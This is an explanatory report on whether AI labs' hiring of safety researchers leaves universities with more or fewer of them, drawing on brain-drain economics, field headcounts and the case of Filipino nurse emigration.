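# How Frontier-Lab Hiring Affects the Supply of AI Safety Researchers in Universities

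## The question, the people counted and where they train

Companies that build advanced AI systems hire many of the people who study how to make those systems safe. Universities trained a large part of that workforce and would like to keep more of it. When a company makes an offer, a university may lose a researcher, along with the teaching and supervision that person did or would have done. But the jobs and salaries also lead some students to train in AI safety instead of another branch of computing, and not all of them will end up at a company. If enough of them stay in academia, universities could have more safety researchers than if the companies had hired nobody.

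Economists have studied the same trade-off since the late 1990s, mainly among workers such as doctors and engineers who leave poorer countries for richer ones. They call the loss "brain drain" and the possible rise in training "brain gain". No known study measures the net effect for AI safety, so any answer has to rely on evidence about parts of the problem, some of it from other professions.

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general AI models. Safety research means technical work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment, the effort to get an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. An alignment researcher might look for a training method that stops a model from flattering its users. Safety research also includes interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained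 model and how that produces its behaviour. An interpretability researcher might trace which internal components become active when the model gives a false answer. Evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, are also safety research. The term excludes law, policy and advocacy, although several of the headcounts below include them.

### How people train

The standard research training in a university is the PhD. A student joins the group of a supervisor, usually a professor, who helps choose the problem, criticises drafts and judges when the work is ready to submit. A PhD takes three or four years in Britain and more often five or six in the United States, where many students start straight from a bachelor's degree. PhD students in computer science usually pay no fees and live on a modest stipend. The money comes from the supervisor's research grants, paid teaching, or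 a scholarship from a government, foundation or company. After graduating, some take temporary postdoctoral posts and compete for professorships, while others join companies, non-profits or government bodies.

Each professor can supervise only a limited number of students at once, so the number of new researchers depends on how many professors stay. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 because lab jobs look attractive will finish around 2030 or later, while a professor who accepts a lab's offer may be gone by the next term.

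Fellowships are also a quicker way into safety research, offering some months of mentored research outside any degree. One of the best known, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), has supported several hundred people since 2021, according to *How much technical talent is there?* (2026), a paper on whether IT consulting firms could supply safety researchers. Fellowship programmes have multiplied since MATS began. Kairos and Constellation, two groups that help build the field, estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring across the field, gives 2,000 to 2,500. Adding these figures to the number of new doctorates could count some people more than once, since a doctoral student can also complete a fellowship,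 and one person can complete two.

### Two meanings of supply

People who argue about whether lab hiring helps or hurts "the supply" of safety researchers may have different quantities in mind. One is the number trained, N: everyone who completes research training in AI safety in a given period, wherever they work afterwards. The other is retained supply, S: those who stay in universities. If a share p of the people trained leaves for industry, then

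S = (1 − p) × N

Suppose that 100 people complete their training each year and 20 of them leave. Universities keep 80. Now the labs hire more, the share who leave rises to 40 per cent, and the better prospects attract 20 extra students. The number trained has gone up by a fifth, to 120, but universities keep only 72. A lab could truthfully point to growth in the field while a head of department truthfully complained of a shortage. Had the same prospects attracted 50 extra students, universities would have kept 90, and both would have had reason to be pleased. (The numbers are invented.)

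The number of people trained may be the better measure for anyone who mainly wants more safety research done. A researcher who joins a lab's safety team keeps doing safety research, and gains access to models and computing that few universities can match. *How much technical talent is there?* argues that outside "a handful of frontier labs and academic groups" few organisations can carry out difficult alignment work at the speed that production requires. On this view, a professor's move to Anthropic may be no loss to safety research.

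Those who worry about retained supply are concerned first with teaching. 80,000 Hours points out that an academic can spend most of the week on research and still train dozens of students over a career, though one who cares little for mentoring will not develop much talent. Lab researchers can mentor fellows and interns, but labs do not award doctorates. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a strong flow of young researchers into technical work but a shortage of senior ones to guide them, and senior researchers are the hardest for a university to replace.

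Open publication is another concern. Academic careers depend on publishing, so university researchers have a strong reason to release results that others can check. Labs publish safety research too, but they choose what to release. Bloomberg's Parmy Olson complains in a March 2026 column in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, that AI firms typically refuse to share details of how they develop their models and what data they use, which makes the technology harder for outsiders to examine. She also cites a Stanford University study from late 2025 that suggests the companies have become more opaque. Her complaint is about the companies' general conduct and does not establish that they hold back safety findings, but it does explain why people want competent researchers who can study these systems from outside.

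The independence of research also matters. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* argues that AI companies want to make money and face pressure to move quickly, without fully accounting for the risks they impose on society. An employee who finds a serious flaw in their company's model is paid by that company and needs its permission to publish. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) marks with an asterisk every reference that a for-profit AI company published or that has more than half of its authors at such a company. The marked papers aren't necessarily wrong, but if nearly every reference in the field carried an asterisk, governments would have little evidence from anyone outside these companies.

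The case for universities can be overstated, because some academics take company money or hold part-time company posts, and non-profits and government institutes also do independent work. Retained supply, as defined above, measures only what universities keep, so it leaves out part of the independent research available to the public.

### How many people there are

All headcounts of the field are rough. 80,000 Hours reports a few dozen people working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI in 2017 and more than a thousand by 2025, including those in policy and other non-technical work. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) estimated 400 people (90 per cent confidence interval 200 to 1,000), about three quarters of them in technical research.

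For 2022 and 2025, 80,000 Hours relies on counts by Stephen McAleese. He estimated about 300 full-time equivalents in technical safety research in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. (Two people who each work half time make one full-time equivalent.) He estimated another 500 in non-technical work in 2025, for a total of 1,100.

McAleese compiled a list of organisations using web searches and an AI research tool. For each organisation, he checked its website, its staff's LinkedIn profiles and its published work, then settled on a number that he described as an intuitive guess. The technical list had 70 entries and 645 full-time equivalents, of which 620 belonged to organisations still active in 2025. Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese agreed to remove the extra row when a reader spotted it, but the duplicate makes little difference because he had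 rounded the total to 600.

The evidence for a doubling since 2022 is weaker than the evidence for the total. McAleese's 2025 model uses each organisation's present size for every year since its founding, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind as far back as 2010. This inflates the early counts and makes growth look slower than it was. His fitted curve rises by 21 per cent a year, but growth from 300 to 600 in three years is about 26 per cent a year. The newer list also includes organisations that the 2022 list had missed, so part of the increase between the two counts comes from a better search. One reader noticed that the new series counted more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while the old one counted fewer than 50. The reader calculated that if later counts keep revising earlier ones upwards in this way, the 2025 figure is probably too low by 50 to 100 per cent.

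The most relevant objection here came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. McAleese had counted 10 people at CHAI, but the researcher thought 18 was closer. He also argued that the list counts people who work at AI safety organisations rather than people who work on AI safety. Much university research on AI safety comes from groups that do not use the label, and some of their members work on little else. He added that many Chinese groups were missing. McAleese accepted the main point and said his count would omit, for example, a language-model researcher who divides their time between alignment methods and ordinary performance tests.

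This matters most for universities, because a non-profit that works on AI safety will usually advertise the fact, while a professor's research group tends to carry the professor's name. McAleese's list has 16 active university or student groups, with about 130 people between them, roughly a fifth of the active total. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind account for 85. Most of the remaining 400 or so work at non-profits, start-ups and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. If the whole university sector were undercounted as badly as CHAI, it would have nearly 240 people. One group is too little evidence for that estimate, but conference papers also suggest an undercount. Of 954 safety papers from two large machine-learning conferences in 2026, only about 150 had an identifiable link to a known safety organisation or funder.

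The lab figures look low too. When the companies declined to give Olson their staff numbers, she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them from LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. Mint reports that Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. It found 119 at Anthropic alone, compared with McAleese's 40. Much of the gap probably comes from Glass.ai's broader definition of safety staff. It included people who protect users' mental health or keep systems secure, fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounty schemes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic still said that the estimate "materially understates" its safety staff, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called the figures too low, but none of the three provided a better number.

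There is no reliable count for 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which draws on material collected in late April of that year, includes such a count in its list of information that somebody ought to publish. Guesses vary with the definition. 80,000 Hours considers McAleese's total of 1,100 a possible undercount, for the same reason as the CHAI researcher, and suggests that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. Elsewhere, in 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, the organisation gives "probably around 1,000" for alignment and control, a narrower group. (Control here means keeping a system from doing harm even if its alignment has failed.)

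McAleese's count of 600 is best treated as a low estimate of the number of people doing technical safety work in 2025. It cannot be used to calculate the hiring share, because it records where people work but not where they trained or what job they left. Programmes expect to train more than three times that many research fellows in 2026 alone, so either the count misses many people or many fellows do not go on to full-time safety work, and probably both.

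Whether lab hiring leaves universities with more or fewer safety researchers depends on how strongly students respond to the prospect of a lab job, which training they choose, how many researchers leave and later return, and whether enough supervisors remain to teach the students who come. The economics of migration offers a way to combine these factors, starting with the conditions under which hiring people away can raise the number who stay.

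## How hiring people away can raise the number who stay

In 1966 Herbert Grubel and Anthony Scott argued that a skilled worker's departure does little harm to those who stay. In a competitive market people earn what they add to output, so when someone emigrates, output falls only by the amount that person was paid. The first economists to study the brain drain, including Grubel and Scott, were not looking for a gain from it.

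Jagdish Bhagwati and Koichi Hamada argued against this reasoning in 1974. *Domestic Distortions, Imperfect Information and the Brain Drain* (Hamada and Bhagwati, 1975) restated their model. In it, the government pays for education, and wages do not fall when there are too many workers, so some educated people have no job. If an emigrant's work was worth more than their wage, the people left behind lose the difference. Emigration can also raise pay at home, because engineers start to compare themselves with colleagues abroad, and employers then hire fewer people. Bhagwati and Hamada called this the emulation effect.

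Their model already let students respond to the prospect of emigration. Commander, Kangasniemi and Winters (2004) explain in the literature survey *The Brain Drain* that better prospects drew more people into education, but this only added to the losses, because the government paid to train the extra graduates and many of them then had no suitable work.

In the late 1990s, some economists took a more favourable view of the extra graduates. In Andrew Mountford's 1997 model, workers are more productive when more of the previous generation was educated, so graduates who stay benefit everyone. The country gains if the hope of emigrating produces more graduates than emigration removes. Stark, Helmenstein and Prskawetz (1997), in *A Brain Gain with a Brain Drain*, reached a similar result by assuming that employers abroad cannot at first tell able migrants from less able ones. In *Brain drain and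 economic growth* (2001), Beine, Docquier and Rapoport used "brain effect" for the extra study encouraged by the prospect of higher pay abroad, and "drain effect" for the loss when some of those people later leave.

None of this shows that a gain is normal. Docquier and Rapoport (2011), who defend the theory in *Globalization, brain drain and development*, claim only that emigration may benefit the country people leave, under conditions economists can specify. To find the equivalent conditions for universities, it helps to start with one student.

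### The student's decision

Suppose that she is choosing between a software job and a doctorate in AI safety. If she completes the doctorate, a lab will hire her with probability p. Otherwise she will work at a university. On money alone, she should train if

p × lab pay + (1 − p) × university pay > pay without training + cost of training

Schiff (2005), in *Brain Gain*, wrote down the same rule for migrants to criticise the conclusions other economists had drawn from it. He rearranged it to show that the prospect of leaving raises the value of an education by p times the gap between foreign and home pay.

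Suppose universities pay $100,000 a year, labs pay $300,000 and the software job pays $110,000. (All pay figures in this section are invented.) Spread over her career, the doctorate costs her the equivalent of $30,000 a year, mostly in earnings she gives up while studying, so she trains only if her expected pay as a researcher is above $140,000. With no chance of a lab job, she expects $100,000 and takes the software job. Each increase of ten percentage points in p, her chance of a lab job, raises her expected pay by $20,000, so she trains once p passes 20%.

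Other students have different break-even points. Some enjoy research enough to do the doctorate on university pay and would train whatever the labs did. Others would train only if they had at least an even chance of a lab job. As p rises, it passes more students' break-even points, so the number trained, N, goes up. Docquier and Rapoport trace much of the older pessimism to models that left out this response or in which all the extra skilled people ended up abroad.

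Some of the people who train for a lab job won't get one. If our student doesn't, she would earn $100,000 at a university, less than she could have earned in software. Commander and colleagues accept that some people in her position will regret training for a lab job. The additional researchers at universities will include some of these people.

The gain also depends on the researchers who aren't hired staying in universities. A researcher whom the labs turn down can still leave for another company, whereas someone who fails to get a visa usually remains in their home country. The basic model leaves out these other departures, so when it is applied to real figures, p has to include every departure to industry.

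### How strong the response must be

Retained supply, S, is (1 − p) × N. A rise in p increases N but lowers the proportion who stay. Differentiating with respect to p gives

change in S = (1 − p) × N′ − N

where N′ is the rate at which the number trained grows as p rises. The first term on the right counts the extra trainees who stay, and the second counts the existing trainees who now leave. S rises only if N′/N is greater than 1/(1 − p). Multiplying both sides by p turns the left-hand side into the training elasticity, which is the percentage rise in the number trained for each one per cent rise in the hiring share. The condition becomes

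training elasticity > p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the ratio of leavers to stayers. When p is 0.2, one person leaves for every four who stay. A one per cent rise in the hiring share, from 0.2 to 0.202, increases departures by one per cent. Those extra departures equal 0.25 per cent of the stayers, so the number trained must grow by at least 0.25 per cent to replace them.

Docquier and Rapoport derive a similar condition for the proportion of skilled people in the remaining population, rather than their number. Their threshold is slightly lower because emigrants leave the population as well as the profession. It equals p/(1 − p) multiplied by the share of people who do not train. In a field as small as AI safety, that share is almost one, so the two conditions are practically the same.

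The elasticity shows whether a small increase in hiring from its current level would help universities. But lab hiring as a whole has left them better off only if the number of researchers trained is more than 1/(1 − p) times what it would have been without the labs.

| Hiring share (p) | Training elasticity above which a little more hiring raises S | Number trained needed to match S with no hiring |
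|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.25 times the no-hiring number |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 3.33 times |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 times |

Both thresholds rise slowly at first and then very fast as the share hired away grows. Schiff gives two extreme cases from medicine. Jamaica had to train five doctors to keep one, equivalent to a hiring share of 80 per cent, and Grenada had to train 22, equivalent to 95.5 per cent. Grenada would have gained doctors from emigration only if the prospect of leaving had multiplied the number in training by more than 22.

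The elasticity is not a useful guide when p is close to zero, because a one per cent increase in p is then almost no change. The version with N′ still works, and it requires the first percentage point of hiring to increase the number trained by more than one per cent. In Docquier and Rapoport's model, the corresponding condition depends on pay. Foreign wages must be far enough above home wages to change people's plans, but people at home must not be too poor to study.

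### A worked example

Suppose 100 people would train each year if labs hired nobody. Labs pay $200,000 more than universities, as before, and every extra $2,000 of expected pay attracts three more trainees. Then the number who train is N = 100 + 300p, and the number who stay in universities is S = (1 − p) × (100 + 300p).

| Hiring share (p) | Number trained (N) | Leave for labs | Stay in universities (S) |
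|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 160 | 32 | 128 |
| one third | 200 | 67 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| two thirds | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 340 | 272 | 68 |

The number of researchers who stay in universities peaks at 133, when labs hire one trainee in three. It falls back to 100, the level without the labs, when they hire two in three, and drops below that if they hire more. When labs hire 80% of trainees, the number trained more than triples, but it would have to grow fivefold to keep 100 researchers in universities.

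When between one third and two thirds of trainees leave for labs, universities have more researchers than they would without labs, but the number falls as the share leaving rises. If half the trainees leave, universities have 25 more researchers than they would without labs, but fewer than if a third had left.

The effect on S depends heavily on how responsive students are. If every $2,000 attracted only one more trainee, N would be 100 + 100p, and S would be below 100 at every level of hiring. When N rises linearly with p from a positive starting number, the training elasticity is always below one, so S must peak before half the trainees leave. In Docquier and Rapoport's model, the response weakens as p rises, which makes it even harder for S to keep growing when p is high.

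Higher pay has a different effect from more hiring. If labs paid $300,000 more than universities and still took one trainee in five, N would rise from 160 to 190 and universities would keep 152 people instead of 128. But higher pay would probably persuade more people to accept lab offers, which would raise p. Universities might also have to raise salaries to compete, which on a fixed budget would mean fewer posts, much as in Bhagwati and Hamada's emulation effect.

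### When students know who will get the job

So far we have assumed that every trainee has the same chance, p, of getting a lab job. Hiring can raise the number who stay only if trainees are uncertain of getting one. If p were 1, everyone who trained would leave and S would be zero. *Can a brain drain be good for growth?*, a working-paper version of Mountford's argument, describes a gain that arises when would-be emigrants cannot be certain of success.

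But labs do not hire at random. Commander and colleagues asked what happens if the employer can identify the ablest people and everybody knows in advance who they are. Suppose that in the example above, where p was 0.2, labs hire the best 32 people instead of a random 32. The student who would have been 101st to train now knows that no lab will hire her, so the labs' salaries do not affect her decision or that of anyone ranked below her. The number trained stays at 100 and universities keep 68, compared with 128 under random hiring.

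According to the survey, a gain is possible only if "the marginal person in education has a positive probability of emigrating". Occasional mistakes by recruiters do not meet this condition. If a lab sometimes hires the 40th-best candidate instead of the 30th, the person deciding whether to train at all still has no prospect of a job there.

This is the most damaging objection to the brain-gain model, but it holds only if labs choose well and students know their chances. A 22-year-old starting a doctorate may have little idea how she will compare with other graduates five years later. If she thinks she might finish near the top, the prospect of a lab job still affects her decision to train, however accurately the lab ranks her. More people then train, as in the lottery, though universities lose the best of them.

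Students may also overrate their chances of being hired. Commander and colleagues recognise that such students will train for jobs they cannot get, but set this aside because they think beliefs should eventually match the facts. Schiff, defending a different assumption, gives a reason to doubt this. A farmer sees crop prices over many seasons and learns from mistakes, but a student decides about education once, and different students make the decision the next year. Over-optimism could therefore last a long time, which would help universities but harm the students who were wrong.

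In the model by Stark and colleagues, as the 2004 survey describes it, foreign firms recognise a qualification but cannot at first judge its holder's ability, so they offer everyone with the same qualification the same wage. Less able migrants therefore earn more than their work is worth. When the firms find out and adjust their pay, some of these migrants go home, with more education than they would have had if nobody could emigrate. The equivalent for universities would be a lab that hires on credentials and later parts with some of its hires. This gain depends on their return to universities, which the simple formula for S leaves out.

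Hamada and Bhagwati noticed the danger of selective recruitment in 1975. They imagined employers at home who pay all workers according to the average because they cannot recognize the most gifted. Foreign recruiters pick out the gifted workers, who had been contributing more than they earned, and hire them away. A university that pays by rank is in a similar position, because when its most productive assistant professor leaves, it loses more in work than it saves in salary.

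Commander and colleagues describe one way for numbers to recover even when recruiters choose perfectly. Sometimes the number of jobs limits how many people train, and plenty of capable people would train if there were more openings. Each departure then creates a vacancy, and somebody else trains to fill it. In the example, this would bring universities back from 68 to 100 but no higher, assuming there are places for the replacements to train. David McKenzie, an economist at the World Bank, considers a brain gain much less likely where medical schools have a fixed quota of students.

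### The ability of those who stay

Schiff's next objection holds even if labs do choose at random. He assumes that education costs everyone the same but benefits more able students more. The most able students would then train even with no prospect of leaving, so that prospect attracts less able students, who lower the group's average ability. Hiring at random from this larger group does not change that average, so a head count of those who stay overstates what the country, or the university, has kept.

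Suppose, in the example, that the best potential student has an ability score of 100 and that scores fall by two points for every ten places down the ranking. With no lab hiring, the 100 people who train have an average score of 90. When labs hire a random fifth, 160 people train and the average falls to 84. Universities then have 28 per cent more people than with no hiring, but the total of their scores is only 19 per cent higher. When labs hire two thirds, universities have the same number of people as with no hiring, but the average score is 70 and the total is 22 per cent lower.

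If labs instead take the best 32 of the 160, and students cannot predict who those will be, the total score still rises by 15 per cent. Universities may still be worse off, because adding up scores treats a few outstanding researchers as replaceable by a larger number of competent ones, and in research they may not be.

The calculation depends on Schiff's assumption about who is undecided. Students may hesitate over a doctorate because they have debts or a good offer from a bank, and neither makes them worse at research. If higher expected pay attracts such students, average ability may not fall and might rise. A 2024 discussion paper, *Benefits and Costs of Brain and Ability Drain*, studies immigration systems that select for skill, such as the American H-1B visa for specialist workers. It finds that migration lowers the average ability of those who stay, but could raise or lower their average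 education and their productive skill, which depends on both ability and education.

Another problem, which Docquier and Rapoport raise, is that the people who train and stay may have learned the wrong things. A medical student who hopes to emigrate might specialise in geriatrics when her own country needs paediatricians. Likewise, a doctoral student who hopes to join a lab might choose a topic that needs more computing power than any university could give her afterwards.

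### Other reasons for a weaker response

Schiff also argues that the prospect of leaving is a weaker incentive to train than the basic rule implies, because unskilled workers can emigrate too, which makes it more attractive not to study. The same applies if labs hire people without research training. Suppose our student has a one in ten chance of a lab job without a doctorate. Her expected pay if she skips the doctorate rises from $110,000 to $129,000, and the chance of a lab job she would need with one to be persuaded to train rises from 20 per cent to nearly 30. If the doctorate did not improve her chances, no hiring share would be high enough to make it worthwhile on money alone. In the extreme case, which Schiff calls a negative brain gain, the opportunity to leave reduces the number who study.

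Risk is another deterrent. After subtracting the cost of the doctorate, she is choosing between a certain $110,000 and a gamble that pays either $270,000 or $70,000. Economists often represent caution by assuming that each doubling of income is worth the same to a person. Under that assumption, she will want about a one in three chance of the lab job, up from the one in five that was enough when only the average mattered to her. This weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, and Docquier and Rapoport still find that a gain is possible when they include the same kind of caution in their model.

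Schiff also argued that many skilled migrants end up in jobs below their level, so emigrating pays less than it appears to. Docquier and Rapoport regard this as a minor problem, citing American survey data on migrants from developing countries. Among those with PhDs, 96 per cent worked in occupations where most people had education beyond secondary school, and two out of 1,936 drove taxis. The objection is weaker still for lab hiring. A safety researcher whom a lab moves to product work may be a loss to the field, but students have the same reason to follow her as long as the lab pays her the same salary.

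### A fixed number of jobs

The model assumes that p does not depend on how many students train. Schiff points out that countries which admit skilled migrants usually set a number, not a percentage, so each additional person who trains reduces everyone else's chances. Labs also have a set number of vacancies at any time.

Suppose labs start hiring 32 researchers a year when universities have been training 100. Students see about a third of graduates going to labs, and 196 of them enrol. By the time they graduate, the 32 jobs are enough for only 16 per cent of the class. The next students notice, and 149 enrol. Enrolment then rises to 164 and eventually settles at 160, as in the table. In this example, there is still a gain when the number of jobs is fixed, but it is smaller than the first large intake suggests. Because a doctorate takes about five years, the swings could take decades to die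 down.

Schiff went further, claiming that in the long run the drain must always exceed the gain. He reasoned that each year adds two groups to the stock of skilled people, those who would have trained anyway and those attracted by the prospect of leaving, and removes those who leave. In a steady state the stock is constant, so departures must equal the two groups combined. Departures must therefore exceed the number attracted by the prospect of leaving, which means a net loss.

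The logic is valid, but nobody in this model retires or dies. Without emigration, the stock of researchers would therefore grow forever, and it can level off only if as many people leave as join. Once people retire, a net loss is no longer inevitable. If one university researcher in twenty retires each year and labs hire nobody, 100 people join each year and the stock settles at 2,000. If labs instead hire half of the 250 people trained, 125 join each year and the stock settles at 2,500. Schiff's claim that the loss requires no special conditions therefore fails, although his objections about selection and ability do not depend on it.

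He and the economists he criticises agree that the number who stay will fall when nearly everyone who trains leaves. They disagree about low hiring shares, where a modest rise in the number who train would be enough to increase the number who stay, but the algebra cannot show whether that rise occurs. Batista, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Brain drain or brain gain?*, argue that the outcome depends largely on how quickly universities and training institutes can produce more graduates. Their evidence comes from cases where a rich country suddenly changed the number of skilled workers it would admit, which let researchers count how many people trained and how many left.

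## What happened when countries lost skilled workers

A third of the doctors trained in Ghana have emigrated. 91 per cent of Ethiopian-born people with a PhD live abroad, as do 62 of the top 100 scorers in the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Batista and colleagues list these figures but warn against treating them as losses. A departure rate gives only the share of people who left. Ghana's loss is the difference between the number of doctors it has and the number it would have had if none could leave.

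The rate can mislead in other ways. Bad hospitals may drive doctors out, and a war may both ruin hospitals and drive doctors out. Some emigrants also trained outside their home country. According to the same review, all the educated emigrants from Tonga and Micronesia took their bachelor's degrees abroad because they had few chances to study at home.

The same caution applies to a computer science department that has lost half its safety group to Anthropic, since some of the group might never have entered the field without the labs. Nobody can observe how many safety researchers the department would have had without the labs, or how many skilled workers Ghana would have had without emigration. Economists have tried to estimate the figure for countries by comparing many of them at once and, more convincingly, by studying sudden changes in visa rules.

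### Comparing countries

In *Brain drain and human capital formation in developing countries*, Beine, Docquier and Rapoport (2008) compared 127 countries and found that more people gain an education, counting those who later leave, where skilled workers have better prospects of emigrating. They then simulated what would have happened otherwise in each country, to see whether it had ended up with more skilled people or fewer.

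Countries with few educated people and a low rate of skilled emigration tended to gain. Countries with many educated people and a high rate tended to lose. There were more losers than winners, and the losers lost relatively more than the winners gained. But the largest developing countries all gained, so the total number of skilled workers in the developing world may have risen. An earlier paper on 50 countries, *Brain Drain and LDCs' Growth*, which Rapoport co-wrote, has the same pattern: the winners were fewer but held nearly 80 per cent of the developing world's population. (LDCs are less developed countries.)

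The outcome depended on a country's existing level of education as well as its emigration rate. The pattern still fits the break-even condition, under which gains become harder to achieve as the share of skilled workers who leave grows. It also favours large countries, because skilled emigration rates fall as population rises, according to IZA World of Labor's *The brain drain from developing countries*.

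By that comparison, university safety research is like a very small country. If the four labs in Glass.ai's count hired everyone in the university groups on McAleese's list, their combined staff would grow by little more than one per cent.

There are good reasons to doubt that the cross-country figures show cause and effect. Emigration prospects may raise education, but education may also raise emigration, because a government that builds good universities will produce graduates who can get foreign visas. The list of winners and losers depends on the estimated link between emigration prospects and education, so any error in that estimate affects the list too. *Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital* (Abarcar and Theoharides, 2021) points out that such comparisons disagree, with some finding an overall drain across the developing world and others a gain.

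Most studies count skilled migrants in the country where they now live. This makes the drain look worse than it is, because the count includes people who studied only after they arrived. Almost half of African-born doctors, for example, trained outside the country of their birth.

In a 2007 study of 53 African countries, Michael Clemens tried to measure whether the emigration of doctors and nurses reduces the number at home. He used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how many emigrate but should not otherwise affect how many a country has. Batista and colleagues report that he found no substantial fall in the number at home where more had left. That result is reassuring about African medicine, but the study still compares countries that differ in many ways, so a sudden change in visa rules makes a better test.

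### Filipino nurses

In 2003 Jaime Galvez-Tan, a former health secretary of the Philippines, said that the country was no longer suffering a brain drain but a "brain hemorrhage of our nurses". The Philippines sends more nurses abroad than any other country, most often to the United States. A nurse in the United States earned about $57,000 a year in the early 2000s, roughly 13 times the pay of a Filipino graduate even after adjusting for prices. The visa also gave the nurse's family legal status.

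American law limits each country to 7 per cent of the year's immigrant visas, so Filipino applicants usually wait for years. In 2000 Congress loosened that limit and released about 130,000 employment visas that had gone unused. In 2005 it set aside another 50,000 for occupations short of workers, including nursing. The number of Filipino nurses leaving for the United States rose from 1,207 in 1999 to 7,323 in 2006. In February 2007 the extra visas ran out, which American immigration officials told Congress they could not have predicted, and the number fell back to about 2,000 a year.

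Enrolment in nursing degrees grew from 90,000 in 2000 to over 400,000 in 2006, and began to fall the next year. Because the degree takes four years, the number of graduates peaked later, rising from about 11,300 in 2002 to about 113,500 in 2009, two years after the extra visas ended. Many students had enrolled hoping for a visa that was no longer available when they graduated.

National totals could reflect other causes, such as growing demand for nurses at home, so Abarcar and Theoharides compared provinces. Some provinces have long-standing ties to the United States, through military bases or through recruiters who once hired workers for Hawaiian sugar plantations. Nurses tend to go where friends and classmates have gone, so a change in American visas affects these provinces more.

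Abarcar and Theoharides split 74 provinces in half by their rate of nurse emigration in 1990, then measured how the gap in nursing enrolment between the halves changed. They allowed for the number of nurses already working in each province, among other things. The gap showed no clear trend before 2000, widened during the visa expansion and closed again after 2007. Any other explanation would have to account for the same rise and fall, in the same provinces, at the same time. The two researchers looked for one in the country's health laws and its number of hospitals and clinics, and found none.

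The average high-migration province had 270 nursing graduates a year before the expansion. Relative to the low-migration provinces, it then produced 666 more graduates a year and lost 32 more nurses a year to the United States, or about 21 extra graduates for each extra nurse who left.

Nursing graduates in the Philippines must pass a national exam before they can practise at home or apply for jobs abroad. Before the expansion, 58 per cent of candidates passed. Abarcar and Theoharides estimate that only 38 per cent of the additional candidates it attracted did. A lower pass rate would follow from Schiff's argument about ability, but hurried new courses would also lower it, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. Even so, an extra 294 people a year passed in the average high-migration province, about nine for every extra nurse who left.

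### Nine nurses or four?

Batista and colleagues repeat the figure of nine, but their review also has a chart showing that 113,775 nurses newly qualified between 2000 and 2006, while 26,835 left for the United States. That is about four new nurses for each one who left, though this ratio and the figure of nine measure different things.

| | Whole country, 2000 to 2006 | Average high-migration province, extra nurses per year |
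|---|---|---|
| Newly licensed | 113,775 | 293.6 |
| Left for the United States | 26,835 | 32 |
| Licensed per nurse who left | 4.2 | 9.2 |

The lower ratio divides everyone who qualified by everyone who left, including the many who would have qualified or emigrated without any new visas. The higher ratio divides extra licences by extra departures, both estimated by comparing provinces. Its licence estimate also continues past 2006, so it includes the very large classes that graduated late in the decade. The national totals behind the lower ratio stop before most of the students whom the visas attracted had finished their degrees.

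Nine licences per extra departure is too high for the whole country in those seven years. Measured against the 1999 level, about 18,400 of the 26,835 departures were extra. At nine licences each, that would mean about 165,000 licences, far more than the number of nurses who qualified.

The national totals cannot show a gain by themselves, because some of the newly licensed nurses would have become nurses anyway. The review subtracts the nurses who left from the newly licensed and calls the remaining 86,940 a net gain. McKenzie, who co-wrote the review, describes all 113,775 newly licensed nurses as "additional" in his World Bank post about it. The evidence for a gain comes from the comparison between provinces.

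The exact ratio depends on the details of the estimate. Abarcar and Theoharides also estimated nine extra licences for each extra departure in the version they published in 2024, but ten in another draft. A much lower ratio would still mean a gain, because the country ends up with more nurses whenever each extra departure brings more than one extra licence.

National totals show that roughly one nurse left the Philippines for every four who qualified, a hiring share of about 24 per cent. In the brain-gain model, a country with that share has to train about 31 per cent more nurses than it would with no emigration to avoid a net loss. Abarcar and Theoharides found that licences rose by 80 per cent in high-migration provinces relative to the others. That is well above the required increase, but the requirement was low because the hiring share was low. At a hiring share of 50 per cent, an 80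 per cent rise would not have been enough.

### The colleges that took the extra students

This could not have happened if the colleges had been full. About 85 per cent of nursing programmes in the Philippines are private. During the expansion, the average high-migration province gained 0.4 more programmes a year than the others, nearly 10 per cent of its starting number. Private colleges that already taught other subjects began to teach nursing, while hardly any new nursing colleges opened.

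Abarcar and Theoharides then sorted provinces by the share of their private colleges that had no nursing programme at the start and could therefore add one. Enrolment rose in provinces where that share was above the median of 80 per cent and barely changed in the others. Students there could see the same American salaries but had fewer places to train.

The estimate for the number of programmes is less robust than the one for enrolment. It loses statistical significance under several alternative sets of controls, in one case because Manila started with many nursing programmes and added few.

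Most of the extra nursing students would otherwise have studied something else, and total college enrolment hardly changed. Abarcar and Theoharides suggest that people may switch subjects more readily than they decide to go to college. They found that the total number of graduates still rose by 12 per cent, because the students who chose nursing were more likely to finish. The switching may have hurt the Philippines if the country needed the engineers or teachers those students would have become. Safety research would gain if students switched to it from other branches of computing.

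The nurses who stayed also needed jobs, and the health system had not grown much. Census figures suggest that by 2010 the average high-migration province had about 1,830 more working nurses because of the visas, a rise of 83 per cent, though the estimate is rough because it uses only three censuses. A government scheme that placed nurses in rural clinics and hospitals for a year hired 20,000 people, which accounts for almost 30 per cent of the increase. Some nurses paid hospitals to work there as "volunteers", under what was officially a training programme. Other graduates went to call centres, which paid better than nursing.

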